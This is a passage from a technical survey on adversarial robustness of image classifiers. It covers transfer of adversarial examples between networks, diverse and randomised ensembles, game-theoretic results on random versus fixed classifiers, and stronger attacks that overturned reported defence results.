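The loss of a deep network has many separate valleys, and the random starting weights help determine which one training ends in. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that networks trained from different starting weights, with the training examples in a different order, reliably end up in different valleys.

Networks with different weights can still behave identically. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They trained networks of three designs on CIFAR-10, and the most accurate, a ResNet-20, reached 90%. The weights of two networks trained from different random starts were almost orthogonal, or about as unrelated as two random lists of numbers.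 Their predicted labels also differed much more than those from successive stages of a single training run.

Fort and colleagues also made variants of one trained network, using dropout or random changes to its weights. At a given accuracy, these variants disagreed with the original less than a separately trained network did. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with more powerful networks. They did not test SAP, but its variants also come from one trained network, so the same probably applies to them.

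These comparisons show that separate training produces variety, but they used unattacked images, so they don't show whether the variety extends to inputs an attacker chooses.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation in 2019, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues used it to design a defence in *DVERGE* (2020). Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. A small perturbation can destroy or reverse these patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features. Training increases a network's reliance on anything that lowers the loss, whatever its starting weights. Networks trained on the same photographs therefore tend to learn many of the same faint patterns.

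The linear cat-and-dog classifier from earlier shows how similar two classifiers must be for the same attack to fool both. Its weights are all the same size, it scores a certain cat picture +2, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers that score by 4.8. Suppose a second classifier of the same kind also scores the picture +2, but its weights have the same sign as the first one's for only 60% of the pixel values. An attack made on the first classifier lowers the second one's score at those pixel values and raises it at the others. Overall, the second score falls by about 1, so the picture is still classified as a cat. The attack would fool both classifiers if about 71% of the signs matched. At twice the budget, just over 60% would be enough.

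*TRS* (2021) proves a related result for deep networks. Consider an attack that always makes network $F$ give a chosen wrong label, using perturbations of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$. The probability that both networks label the original image correctly and the attack also works on network $G$ is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

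Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either network has for the chosen wrong label. $B$ limits the length of the gradients and $\beta$ limits how fast they change. $S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The bound rises with $S$, but only through the factor in large brackets, which is 2 for identical gradients and 1.71 for gradients at right angles. If $B$ or $\beta$ is large, the denominator can reach zero and the bound then guarantees nothing, so making gradients differ is not enough by itself.

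In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) look for the cause inside the networks. They study networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, an arrangement called superposition, so changing one feature also changes the values the network computes for others. An attacker can combine many of these small side effects.

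One experiment tested this with a small linear network trained to identify which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. When the inputs were independent of one another, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When inputs were active together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern governed which inputs were active together, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred.

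The arrangements differed only by a rotation, and Stevinson and colleagues prove that a rotation leaves the best attack unchanged. Two networks can therefore have very different weights and still share their adversarial examples.

Real photographs also contain many things that occur together. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the pattern of overlap between classes was similar from seed to seed, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 depending on how tightly the researchers restricted the last layer. They did not report transfer rates for these larger networks, so the 98% applies only to the small one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on small models and a ResNet-18 and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this account to the earlier one.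 In small models, adversarial training led networks to represent fewer features, dropping the non-robust ones.

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example will work on a network the attacker has never seen. An attacker can still raise the success rate over many images.

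### Sharma's experiments

Sharma tested both random initialisation and SAP to get a varied set of networks. The initialisation test used ResNet-20s that were about 85% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table compares their accuracy on adversarial examples made on the network under test and on examples made on a network with the same design but different starting weights. MI-FGSM is a version of FGSM that takes several steps and carries momentum from one to the next.

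| Attack | Made on the same network | Made on a differently started network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.2% | 76.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 31.0% | 81.8% |
| PGD | 26.6% | 73.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 29.2% | 82.0% |

The difference is large, but the attacks were weak. PGD normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about 0% at the usual budget, and another ResNet-20 in the same paper fell to 3.8%. A small perturbation budget may be part of the reason. Sharma set it at 0.03 for images rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If the limit applied to the rescaled values, it was about 0.0075 on the usual scale, or two pixel levels out of 255. The linear example suggests that a larger budget would also have helped the adversarial examples transfer.

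Adversarially trained networks may share more weaknesses than the networks Sharma tested. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, examples made against a separately trained copy of the network caused 62% as much loss of accuracy as examples made against the network itself. The figure for PGD in Sharma's test was about 19%, although the budgets and attack settings were different.

Sharma then trained 100 networks from different random seeds and took a majority vote of their predictions, comparing different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data).

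| Epochs | Average network, clean | Vote, clean | Average network, attacked | Vote, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.5% | 80.9% | 64.1% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 88.7% | 64.3% | 72.0% |
| 20 | 85.7% | 91.9% | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| 30 | 87.4% | 92.6% | 64.0% | 69.7% |

Voting improved accuracy almost as much on clean images as it did under attack. The gains were 9.4 and 9.6 percentage points after four epochs, and 5.2 and 5.7 after thirty. Much of the improvement under attack may therefore be the ordinary benefit of combining several classifiers.

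Longer training made the networks' failures under attack more alike. After four epochs, voting removed 27% of the average network's errors under attack, but after thirty it removed only 16%. On clean images, the share it removed rose from 33% to 41%. Sharma's explanation is that networks with different starting weights reach more similar solutions as training goes on. They may instead keep making different mistakes on clean images while learning more of the same faint patterns. Sharma chose ten epochs as a compromise. Compared with thirty, this lowered clean accuracy by about four points and raised accuracy under attack by 2.3 points.

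Sharma does not name the attack or its perturbation budget in this experiment. The average network kept about 64% accuracy, whereas even FGSM reduced one of the ResNet-20s to 37% when aimed directly at it, so the examples probably came from another network or from a very weak attack. Sharma also does not describe an attack on all 100 networks together. Their vote is a fixed classifier, so an attacker who obtained the weights could run PGD on the networks' average loss.

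The SAP test described earlier had similar limits. At the best setting, pruning raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM from 15.6% to 28.2%. Sharma made the adversarial examples on the unpruned network with a budget of 0.05, then averaged the accuracy of 50 randomly pruned versions without combining their predictions by vote. The one-step attack did not account for the pruning, so the 12.6-point gain is little evidence of how pruning would perform against a serious attack.

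It is also unclear whether Sharma started from an adversarially trained network. The paper describes the ResNet-18 as adversarially trained, but its 15.6% is closer to the 13.3% reported elsewhere in the paper for an ordinary ResNet-18 under FGSM than to the 42.8% given for an adversarially trained one. The paper presents random initialisation and SAP as complementary, but no experiment combines them.

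### Attacking many networks at once

An attacker who lacks the defender's weights can train several substitutes and look for a perturbation that fools them all. This works because averaging the substitutes' gradients strengthens what the networks have in common and tends to cancel their differences.

Suppose that each classifier in the linear example has a 75% chance of matching a common pattern of signs at any given pixel value. Two classifiers then agree on about 62.5% of the signs, and an attack made on one lowers the other's score by only 1.2, which is too little to turn a score of +2 negative. But an attacker who has never seen the target's weights can train nine substitutes and use the majority sign at each pixel value. This attack lowers the target's score by about 2.2, which is enough to succeed.

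Sharma's own results also support this. For each of four network designs, Sharma averaged the gradients of the other three to make MI-FGSM examples. These examples lowered the fourth network's accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points more than the best examples made on any one of those three. Sharma took the remaining accuracy of 75% to 82% as support for using varied networks, but the attacker had only three substitutes, and none of them shared the target's design.

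Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested the idea on a file-type classifier that Google uses to direct email attachments to the right malware scanner. With a small, fixed number of changes to a file, a direct attack succeeded 90% of the time. When they retrained the classifier from a new random seed, attacks made on one version fooled another only 35% of the time. But as the attacker trained more substitute classifiers, the success rate rose close to that of a direct attack, so retraining made the attack more work without removing the weakness. Google instead deployed a defence that scrambles the classifier's input with a secret key.

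The defender can also hold a pool of networks, as Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) proposed in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. They trained up to 50 networks from different starting weights and gave the attacker full knowledge of one. The defender then answered with a randomly chosen network or with a majority vote. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has a confidence setting that controls by how much the wrong label must outscore the others on the attacked network. At zero, the attack stops as soon as the wrong label scores highest.

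| Images | Attack confidence | Network known to the attacker | Random pick from 50 | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.0% | 80.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.1% | 57.5% | 63.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 0.0% | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 20 | 0.0% | 59.6% | 67.4% |
| German traffic signs | 0 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 0.1% | 33.4% | 47.9% |

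The results at zero confidence make the defence look stronger than it is, because an example that has only just crossed one network's boundary between two labels will often fail to cross another's. Raising the confidence to 20 made the average CIFAR-10 perturbation about three and a half times as long, but at 1.15 it was still shorter than the 1.74 that the usual 8/255 budget allows.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked ten networks at once, drawn from a pool of 100, while another ten answered by vote. Fooling ten together took a larger perturbation than fooling one. The voting networks resisted the attack at zero confidence, but their advantage shrank as confidence rose, especially from 10 upwards. They argue that if attackers use substitute networks, a defender could train more networks and keep those secret. This would work only if the new networks differed enough from the attacker's, which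 substitute attacks put in doubt.

They suspected that transfer was highest for traffic signs because the weights of those networks varied least. But the comparison covers only three sets of images, and variation in weights is a poor guide to variation in behaviour. Transfer may instead have been highest because traffic signs contain more of the regularities that lead every network to learn the same features.

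### Training networks to differ

If random starts do not make networks different enough, the defender can train them to differ. Tramèr and colleagues attacked three voting ensembles built on this idea. One of them, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their weights and activations at different numerical precisions. A vote changes abruptly and has no useful gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities instead and ran 100 steps of PGD on the loss of that average. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5% at a perturbation size of 0.031. The attack was not ideal, because two wrong networks are enough to win the vote and the average also includes the third.

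The defence based on error-correcting codes gives each network a different task, such as separating cats, ships and trucks from everything else. The ensemble then picks the label whose expected pattern of answers is closest to the networks' actual answers. The networks' weaknesses were still too similar, and the attack described earlier reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, which encourages the networks in an ensemble to rank the wrong labels differently. Shown a cat, one network might rank "dog" second and another "frog", in the hope that an attacker cannot easily push both towards the same mistake. Tramèr and colleagues cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 0% at a budget of 0.01. They had noticed that its reported accuracy at 0.02 was 30.4%, above the 27.8% for an adversarially trained network, and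 that the original evaluation used only ten steps for each PGD-style attack.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) works on the gradients directly. Its training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta_i,x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{GAL},$$

where $N$ is the number of networks, and the gradient alignment loss, GAL, is high when their gradients point in similar directions. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on diversity, at some cost in clean accuracy. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) objects that the method does not balance the size of the networks' gradients. If one network's gradient is much larger than the others', it can dominate the average that an attacker follows.

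A more basic problem is that the networks' gradients may differ at the original image but align after a few steps of PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step.

DVERGE tries to give each network different weaknesses. To train networks A and B, it takes a picture of a truck and a picture of a cat, then alters the truck picture, within a small limit, until one of A's hidden layers responds almost as it does to the cat. The altered picture still looks like a truck, but it contains faint patterns that A uses to recognise cats. B then learns to label it "truck", so that it doesn't rely on the same patterns. The networks take turns, each learning from images made using the others. Yang and colleagues designed this mainly to stop attacks from transferring between networks, and suggest adding adversarial training to protect against a white-box attacker.

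TRS, the method that accompanies the bound on transfer, pushes the networks' gradients towards right angles to each other and makes them smaller. The target is a right angle because networks with gradients in opposite directions would contradict each other. To shrink the gradients, TRS searches around each image during training for the point where they are longest and penalises their length there.

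*TRS* compares these methods on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows every network in the ensemble. The fourth row shows the effect of pushing the gradients towards right angles without making them smaller.

| Training method | FGSM, budget 0.02 | PGD, 50 steps, budget 0.01 | PGD, 50 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
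| Gradient directions only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With gradient directions alone, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM but zero under PGD, even at half the budget. An attacker who takes many steps can evidently find perturbations that fool the ensemble even when its networks have different gradients at the starting image.

DVERGE and TRS resist attack better, but the perturbations tested are small. At 0.02, about two-thirds of the usual limit, TRS keeps 15.1% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' single adversarially trained network kept 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD at the full limit. The 15.1% may also be too high, because the same comparison gives ADP 9.0% at 0.01, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced ADP's accuracy to 0% at that limit.

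*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes later methods that combine diversity with adversarial training, or that save time by training on faster but weaker attacks. Adding adversarial training makes it harder to tell how much of any robustness comes from diversity. A fair test would compare the ensemble with one of the same size that was adversarially trained without a diversity term, attacking each ensemble as a whole.

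## Can a random classifier beat every fixed one in theory?

A random classifier can beat every fixed one if the comparison includes only simple fixed classifiers, if the attacker is penalised for each change to the input, or if there are three or more labels. With two labels and no penalty, some fixed classifier always does at least as well as the random one, although it may be more complicated than the networks the defender started with.

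Unlike the experiments so far, the theorems don't depend on how researchers trained their networks or how hard they attacked them. They assume a white-box attacker who always finds the worst perturbation within the budget, and compare defences by adversarial risk, the expected share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under this attack. A robust accuracy of 55% corresponds to a risk of 45%.

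### When each change costs the attacker something

Rafael Pinot and colleagues proved the best-known result in favour of randomness in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). Their game has two labels, say "cat" and "dog". The attacker gains 1 point for each mistake the classifier makes and loses λ points, where λ is between 0 and 1, for each input changed. In another version, the penalty depends on the size of the change. The defender can use any classifier that computes a continuous score and answers "cat" when the score is positive. Both cats and dogs can appear anywhere among the possible inputs, though perhaps rarely.

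Under these assumptions, the game has no equilibrium in which both sides stick to a single choice. Against any fixed classifier, the best attack targets the strip on the cat side that lies within the budget of the boundary. It pushes every cat in the strip over to the dog side but leaves the dogs there alone, because the classifier already mislabels them and moving them would incur the penalty λ with no benefit. After the attack the strip contains only dogs, so the defender would do better to label it "dog", but then a different attack becomes the best one.

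The argument depends on the penalty. Suppose there is no penalty for changing inputs, and cats and dogs form two equal bell curves on a line, with the boundary midway between them. The attacker can push every input towards the boundary by the full budget, even those that won't cross it. Unless the budget is large enough to carry the curves past each other, the midpoint remains the best boundary, and neither side has a reason to change. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial, and prove that any penalty for pointless changes eliminates it.

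A fixed classifier can still be best when there is no equilibrium. In the earlier game with networks A and B, no pair of fixed choices is stable, yet A and B are equally good. Pinot and colleagues therefore needed a further theorem to show that chance helps. They prove that for any fixed classifier, some mix of two classifiers gives the attacker a strictly lower best score after penalties. The mix uses the original classifier most of the time, and otherwise uses the best reply to the worst attack on the original. In the proof, this second classifier gives the same labels as the original except in the strip, which it labels "dog".

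The table shows the attacker's best score per input when λ is 0.1 and the defender uses the original 95% of the time.

| Input | Original only | 95% original, 5% replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in the strip | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog in the strip | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Cat just beyond the strip | 0 | 0 |
| Dog just across the boundary | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The mix does better on dogs and no worse on cats. The attacker has no reason to push cats from just beyond the strip into it, because that would fool only the replacement and so incur a penalty of 0.1 for a 5% chance of success. The theorem requires the replacement's probability to be smaller than the penalty λ. That probability is also the gain on each affected dog, so the guaranteed advantage vanishes as λ approaches zero.

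Pinot and colleagues also illustrate the idea with a drawing of two sets of points. An attacker can fool the best ordinary classifier on 8 of them. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but allows 4 new ones, leaving 7. Mixing the ordinary classifier half and half with its best reply makes 6 of the original 8 attacks succeed only half the time, but adds 3 new attacks that also succeed half the time. The attacker then fools the mixture on an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 points.

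This comparison leaves out the option of using the best reply all the time. On the same figures, the six weakened attacks would then fail and the three new ones would always succeed, leaving 5, unless the attacker could fool the best reply in some other way.

Both theorems cover only attackers who do not randomise, because Pinot and colleagues knew of no efficient randomised attack. If the defender commits first, this restriction does not matter, because the attacker gains nothing by randomising over perturbations. But the theorems do not settle whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides can randomise.

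### When both sides randomise

Laurent Meunier and colleagues settled that question in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), this time with no penalty for changing inputs. Their first example places the inputs on a line. Half are dogs at 0, and the other half are cats, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier answers "cat" only to the left of −1/2, and another only to the right of 1/2.

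An attacker can make either classifier wrong on every input by moving the cats to 0 and the dogs to whichever end the classifier labels "cat". If the defender instead picks one of the two classifiers at random with equal probability, the attack on each dog works only half the time, so the risk falls from 1 to 3/4. Even if the attacker goes first and announces that a coin toss will send each dog left or right, the defender can't get the risk below 3/4 with these two classifiers.

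Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of moves doesn't matter in such games, as von Neumann did for finite ones. Their theorem allows infinitely many classifiers and perturbations, but it requires that the loss have an upper limit and that an input exactly on the boundary count as a mistake. The attacker always has a best strategy, while the defender may not have one but can get as close as desired to the lowest possible risk, so the game has approximate equilibria.

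An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the defender, and its existence does not show that the defender needs to randomise, because the theorem also holds when the best "mix" puts all the probability on one classifier. In the example on the line, a classifier that always answers "dog" gets only the cats wrong, so its risk is 1/2, lower than the mix's 3/4. The mix is best only for a defender limited to those two classifiers.

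### Computing a good mix

Meunier and colleagues give a procedure for finding a good mix of a finite set of trained classifiers. It starts with equal probabilities, finds the worst attack on the current mix, shifts probability away from the classifiers that do badly against that attack, and repeats. With $L$ classifiers and $T$ rounds, the best mix found has a risk within $2\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum. For four classifiers, 10,000 rounds bring the risk within four percentage points of the optimum.

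That guarantee assumes an optimal attack in every round, and finding one is usually NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) shows how to compute optimal attacks on a random choice among linear classifiers. For deep networks, the defender has to use an approximate attack such as PGD, so the guarantee no longer holds.

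The defender also wants to train the networks as well as choose their probabilities. Meunier and colleagues alternated between training ResNet-18s on attacks against the current mix and updating the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, they reported a gain of more than one percentage point over a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

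*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; not the team behind the resizing defence) proposes FRAT, a method with a convergence proof. In each round, FRAT trains every network for one step on the current adversarial examples and shifts probability towards the networks with lower loss. It then makes new adversarial examples using PGD with a little random noise, so that the attacker also plays a random strategy.

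The proof covers an idealised version of FRAT that changes continuously instead of in steps and starts with a mix spread over every possible setting of the weights. This version approaches an equilibrium at a rate of roughly $1/T$, where $T$ is the running time. The real algorithm used at most four networks. The proof also requires a smooth loss, so it does not apply to a simple count of mistakes.

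Xie and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with two versions of Auto-PGD adapted to random classifiers. The table gives accuracy under the two attacks combined.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network, adversarial training | 80.6% | 47.6% |
| Meunier and colleagues' method, four networks | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| FRAT, two networks | 81.1% | 48.5% |
| FRAT, four networks | 81.6% | 49.4% |

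FRAT's best result is 1.8 points above the single network's, but training takes about four times as long. This test did not reproduce the gain that Meunier and colleagues reported, and boosted adversarial training, a method based on Pinot and colleagues' theorem, did worse than the single network. The comparison lacks a fixed classifier that averages the outputs of FRAT's four networks, so it can't show whether the small gain comes from choosing a network at random or just from having more networks.

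### Combining networks instead of choosing one

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much a mix gains over its members. For each input, they take the probability of picking a network that the attacker could fool if attacking it alone. From this they subtract the largest probability of picking a network that one and the same perturbation fools. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the coin game, and prove that

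$$\text{risk of the mix} = \text{average risk of its members} - \text{average gap}.$$

In an earlier example, an attacker could fool A and B separately on every image, so their average risk is 100%. The attacker could fool both at once on 60% of the images. The gap is 0 on those images and 1/2 on the other 40%, or 20% on average, so the mix has a risk of 80%, as before. A result for two networks in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) is a special case of this formula.

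A mix beats its best member only if the average gap offsets the higher risk of the other members. If two networks have robust accuracies of 50% and 40%, an even mix has a risk of 55% minus the average gap. It beats the better network, whose risk is 50%, only if that gap is more than five percentage points.

The formula compares a mix with its own members, but a defender can also combine the members into a new fixed classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with one cat and three dogs at four points on a plane. The cat makes up half the data and each dog a sixth. No classifier with a straight boundary has a risk below 1/3, while an even mix of two such classifiers has a risk of 1/4. The last column of the table adds a fixed rule that outputs "cat" only if both classifiers do.

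| Point | Line 1 | Line 2 | Even mix | "Cat" only if both say so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | right | right | right |
| Left dog | right | wrong | right half the time | right |
| Right dog | wrong | right | right half the time | right |
| Bottom dog | wrong | wrong | right half the time | right |
| Risk | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

An attacker can fool either line about the bottom dog, but no single perturbation fools both, so a rule that combines the two lines is always right. The random classifier beats every straight boundary but does worse than this combined rule, whose boundary is a wedge formed by the two lines.

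With two labels, some such combination always does at least as well as the mix. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a random classifier labels $x$ "cat". For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $p_t$ be the fixed classifier that answers "cat" whenever $p(x)$ is above $t$. Writing $R$ for the risk, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

$$R(p) \;\ge\; \int_0^1 R(p_t)\,dt \;\ge\; \inf_t R(p_t).$$

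The random classifier's risk is at least the average over all the thresholds, and the best threshold can't be worse than the average.

This works because, with two labels, the attacker can only raise or lower one number. Against a picture of a cat, the best attack makes $p(x)$ as low as possible, say 0.3. This image fools every classifier with a threshold of 0.3 or more, and no perturbation fools the classifiers with lower thresholds. The same perturbation is the worst one for every threshold, so choosing a threshold at random would gain nothing.

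For an equal mix of $M$ networks, the thresholds become voting rules that answer "cat" if at least $k$ of the networks do. In the four-point example, requiring one "cat" vote gives a risk of 1/2 and requiring two gives 0, which average to the mix's 1/4. In the example on the line, the two classifiers never answer "cat" for the same input, so requiring two votes means always answering "dog". That gives a risk of 1/2 and requiring one vote gives 1, which average to the mix's 3/4. The best $k$ depends on the data and need not be a majority. However, picking one network at random takes less computation than voting, which requires running all of them.

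Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that mixing classifiers gives no advantage if the defender's set of fixed classifiers already contains every "both" and "either" combination of its members. Classifiers with straight boundaries do not meet this condition. Neural networks of a given size may not meet it either, but a somewhat larger network can compute the combination.

This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' proof that some mix beats any given fixed classifier, because their proof assumes a penalty for changing inputs. Without that penalty in the strip example, the attacker would push cats from just beyond the strip into it for even a 5% chance of success. The attacker would also move dogs already in the strip farther onto the cat side, where both classifiers mislabel them. The mix's risk would then be exactly 95% of the original's plus 5% of the replacement's, so one of the two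 would do at least as well alone. Their boundaries are parallel, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that classifiers with parallel boundaries never have a matching penny gap.

Pinot and colleagues' theorem does not apply to standard tests of robust accuracy, because those tests do not penalise the attacker for changes within the perturbation budget. The theorem fits an attacker who gives up when success is unlikely, perhaps because each attempt risks detection.

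### Three or more labels

The threshold argument fails with three labels, because a single number no longer describes the classifier's choice. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain this with an example from García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim. Suppose the data consist of three equally common pictures, one each of a cat, a dog and a frog. The attacker can turn any two of the pictures into the same input, but not all three.

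A fixed classifier must give each of these shared inputs one label. A picture is safe only if every input within its reach gets that picture's label, so at most one of the three can be safe, and the risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can toss a coin between the two possible labels wherever two pictures overlap. It then gets every picture right at least half the time, for a risk of 1/2, which is lower than any fixed classifier can achieve here.

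Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) extend this example in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. They study data made up of separate points and treat the defender's task as a set-packing problem, in which the goal is to choose as many non-overlapping sets as possible. They identify three conditions the data must meet for randomness to help, and construct cases with several labels where randomness substantially lowers the best possible risk.

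The cat, dog and frog example cannot occur under the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which limits each pixel value separately. The inputs within reach of a picture then form a box. If every two of these boxes overlap, they all share a point, so the attacker could move all three pictures there. A loop of five pictures does work under this budget, if each picture's box overlaps only those of its two neighbours and no neighbours share a label. A fixed classifier can then protect only two of the five, for a robust accuracy of 40%, while a random one reaches 50%.

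Such examples also work only if some pictures from different classes are very close together. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 pictures can be turned into the same image only if they differ by at most 16 levels in each of their 3,072 colour values, which must be rare for pictures of different things. If there were no such pairs, some fixed classifier would be right about every picture under every allowed perturbation, and no random classifier could beat it. Any advantage of random defences on CIFAR-10 therefore probably comes from the limits of the fixed networks that people know how to train.

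### Votes over draws made in advance

A threshold classifier uses the exact probability $p(x)$, which nobody can compute for a defence with a vast number of possible draws. The defender can instead make a number of draws once, store them, and answer every query by a majority vote over them. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a general procedure for replacing a robust random classifier with a fixed one while preserving its robustness. They applied it to Random Projection Filters, an existing random defence, and found that the defence became more robust against various attacks.

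The obvious danger is that the attacker, knowing the stored draws, will find a perturbation on which most of them happen to fail. A standard counting argument shows that enough draws prevent this. Suppose the random classifier labels every allowed version of an image correctly with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above 1/2. The chance that a vote of $n$ independent draws gets one particular version wrong is at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. If the image has $N$ allowed versions, a vote that is right on all of them exists once

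$$n > \frac{\ln N}{2(p-1/2)^2}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has at most $17^{3072}$ versions within 8/255, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700. About 27,000 draws are therefore enough if $p$ is 0.9, and about 435,000 if $p$ is 0.6. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer draws may be enough in practice.

A vote cannot preserve every measure of robustness, though, because it nearly always fails on images that most draws mislabel in the same way. In the cat, dog and frog example, no fixed classifier matches the random one's average accuracy, so no vote can either. But with enough draws, voting can at most double the risk, because a majority vote then fails only on images for which some perturbation makes the random classifier wrong at least half the time. If the random classifier's risk is 20%, such images make up at most 40% of the data.

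## When does picking one of several networks at random help?

Picking one of several networks at random helps when the networks are about equally robust and the attacker often can't fool two of them with the same perturbation. In the best experiments on CIFAR-10 so far, a randomised ensemble is three to five percentage points more accurate under attack than one adversarially trained network. An earlier method seemed to add 13 points, but the gain disappeared under a better attack.

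### Boosted adversarial training

The earlier method came from the theorem that some mix of two classifiers beats any fixed one when the attacker pays for each change. In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues turned its proof into a procedure called boosted adversarial training:

1. Train a first network by adversarial training, using 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031.
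2. Attack the first network on the training images and save the altered images.
3. Train a second network on the altered images in the ordinary way, without attacking the second network itself.

The defender answers each query with one of the two networks. After trying various probabilities, Pinot and colleagues used the first network 80% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, picking one of several networks at random had a reported accuracy of 55% under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on clean images was lower, at 80% compared with 83%. On CIFAR-100, reported accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 40%.

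These figures come from 100 steps of averaged-loss PGD, which follows the gradient of the two networks' average loss, weighted by how often the defender uses each network. (Several papers on randomised ensembles call this attack APGD, which elsewhere means Auto-PGD.) Because there are only two networks, the attacker can compute the average exactly instead of estimating it from random draws. The test therefore seemed to meet the usual standard for attacking a random defence.

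The ensemble's result under the Carlini–Wagner attack looked suspicious even then. Doubling the perturbation's allowed Euclidean length from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the single network's accuracy from 60% to 35%, but the ensemble's only from 60% to 53%. The test replaced any adversarial example above the limit with the clean image, so an attack that overshot counted as a failure. Pinot and colleagues pointed out that their method came with no guarantee and that better attacks always appear.

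*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) rebuilt the defence with two ResNet-20s. Under PGD, the first network had 45.7% accuracy and the second had 0%, because the second had not been trained against attacks on itself. Yet the ensemble had 61.1% accuracy under averaged-loss PGD when the defender used the first network about 90% of the time.

The ensemble's accuracy under attack cannot be as high as 61.1%. An attacker can ignore the average loss and attack one network at a time. On the 54.3% of images where PGD fools the first network, the attacker submits that example, and the defender is right at most 10% of the time. On the other 45.7%, the attacker fools the second network instead, and the defender is right at most 90% of the time. The ensemble's accuracy is therefore at most 46.5%. The 61.1% figure was too high because averaged-loss PGD missed perturbations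 that ordinary PGD finds easily.

### Why averaging the loss can fail

Two linear classifiers are enough to show what goes wrong. Take a cat picture with two pixels, and measure the change to each pixel as a fraction of the budget, so that $d_1$ and $d_2$ lie between −1 and 1. The classifiers' scores are

$$A = 0.6 - 0.6\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2, \qquad B = 0.6 + 0.2\,d_1 - 0.6\,d_2,$$

and a positive score means "cat". The defender picks A or B by tossing a coin.

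| Perturbation | Score of A | Score of B | Average loss | Fools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | neither |
| Raise both pixels | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | neither |
| Raise pixel 1, lower pixel 2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.51 | A |
| Lower pixel 1, raise pixel 2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0.51 | B |

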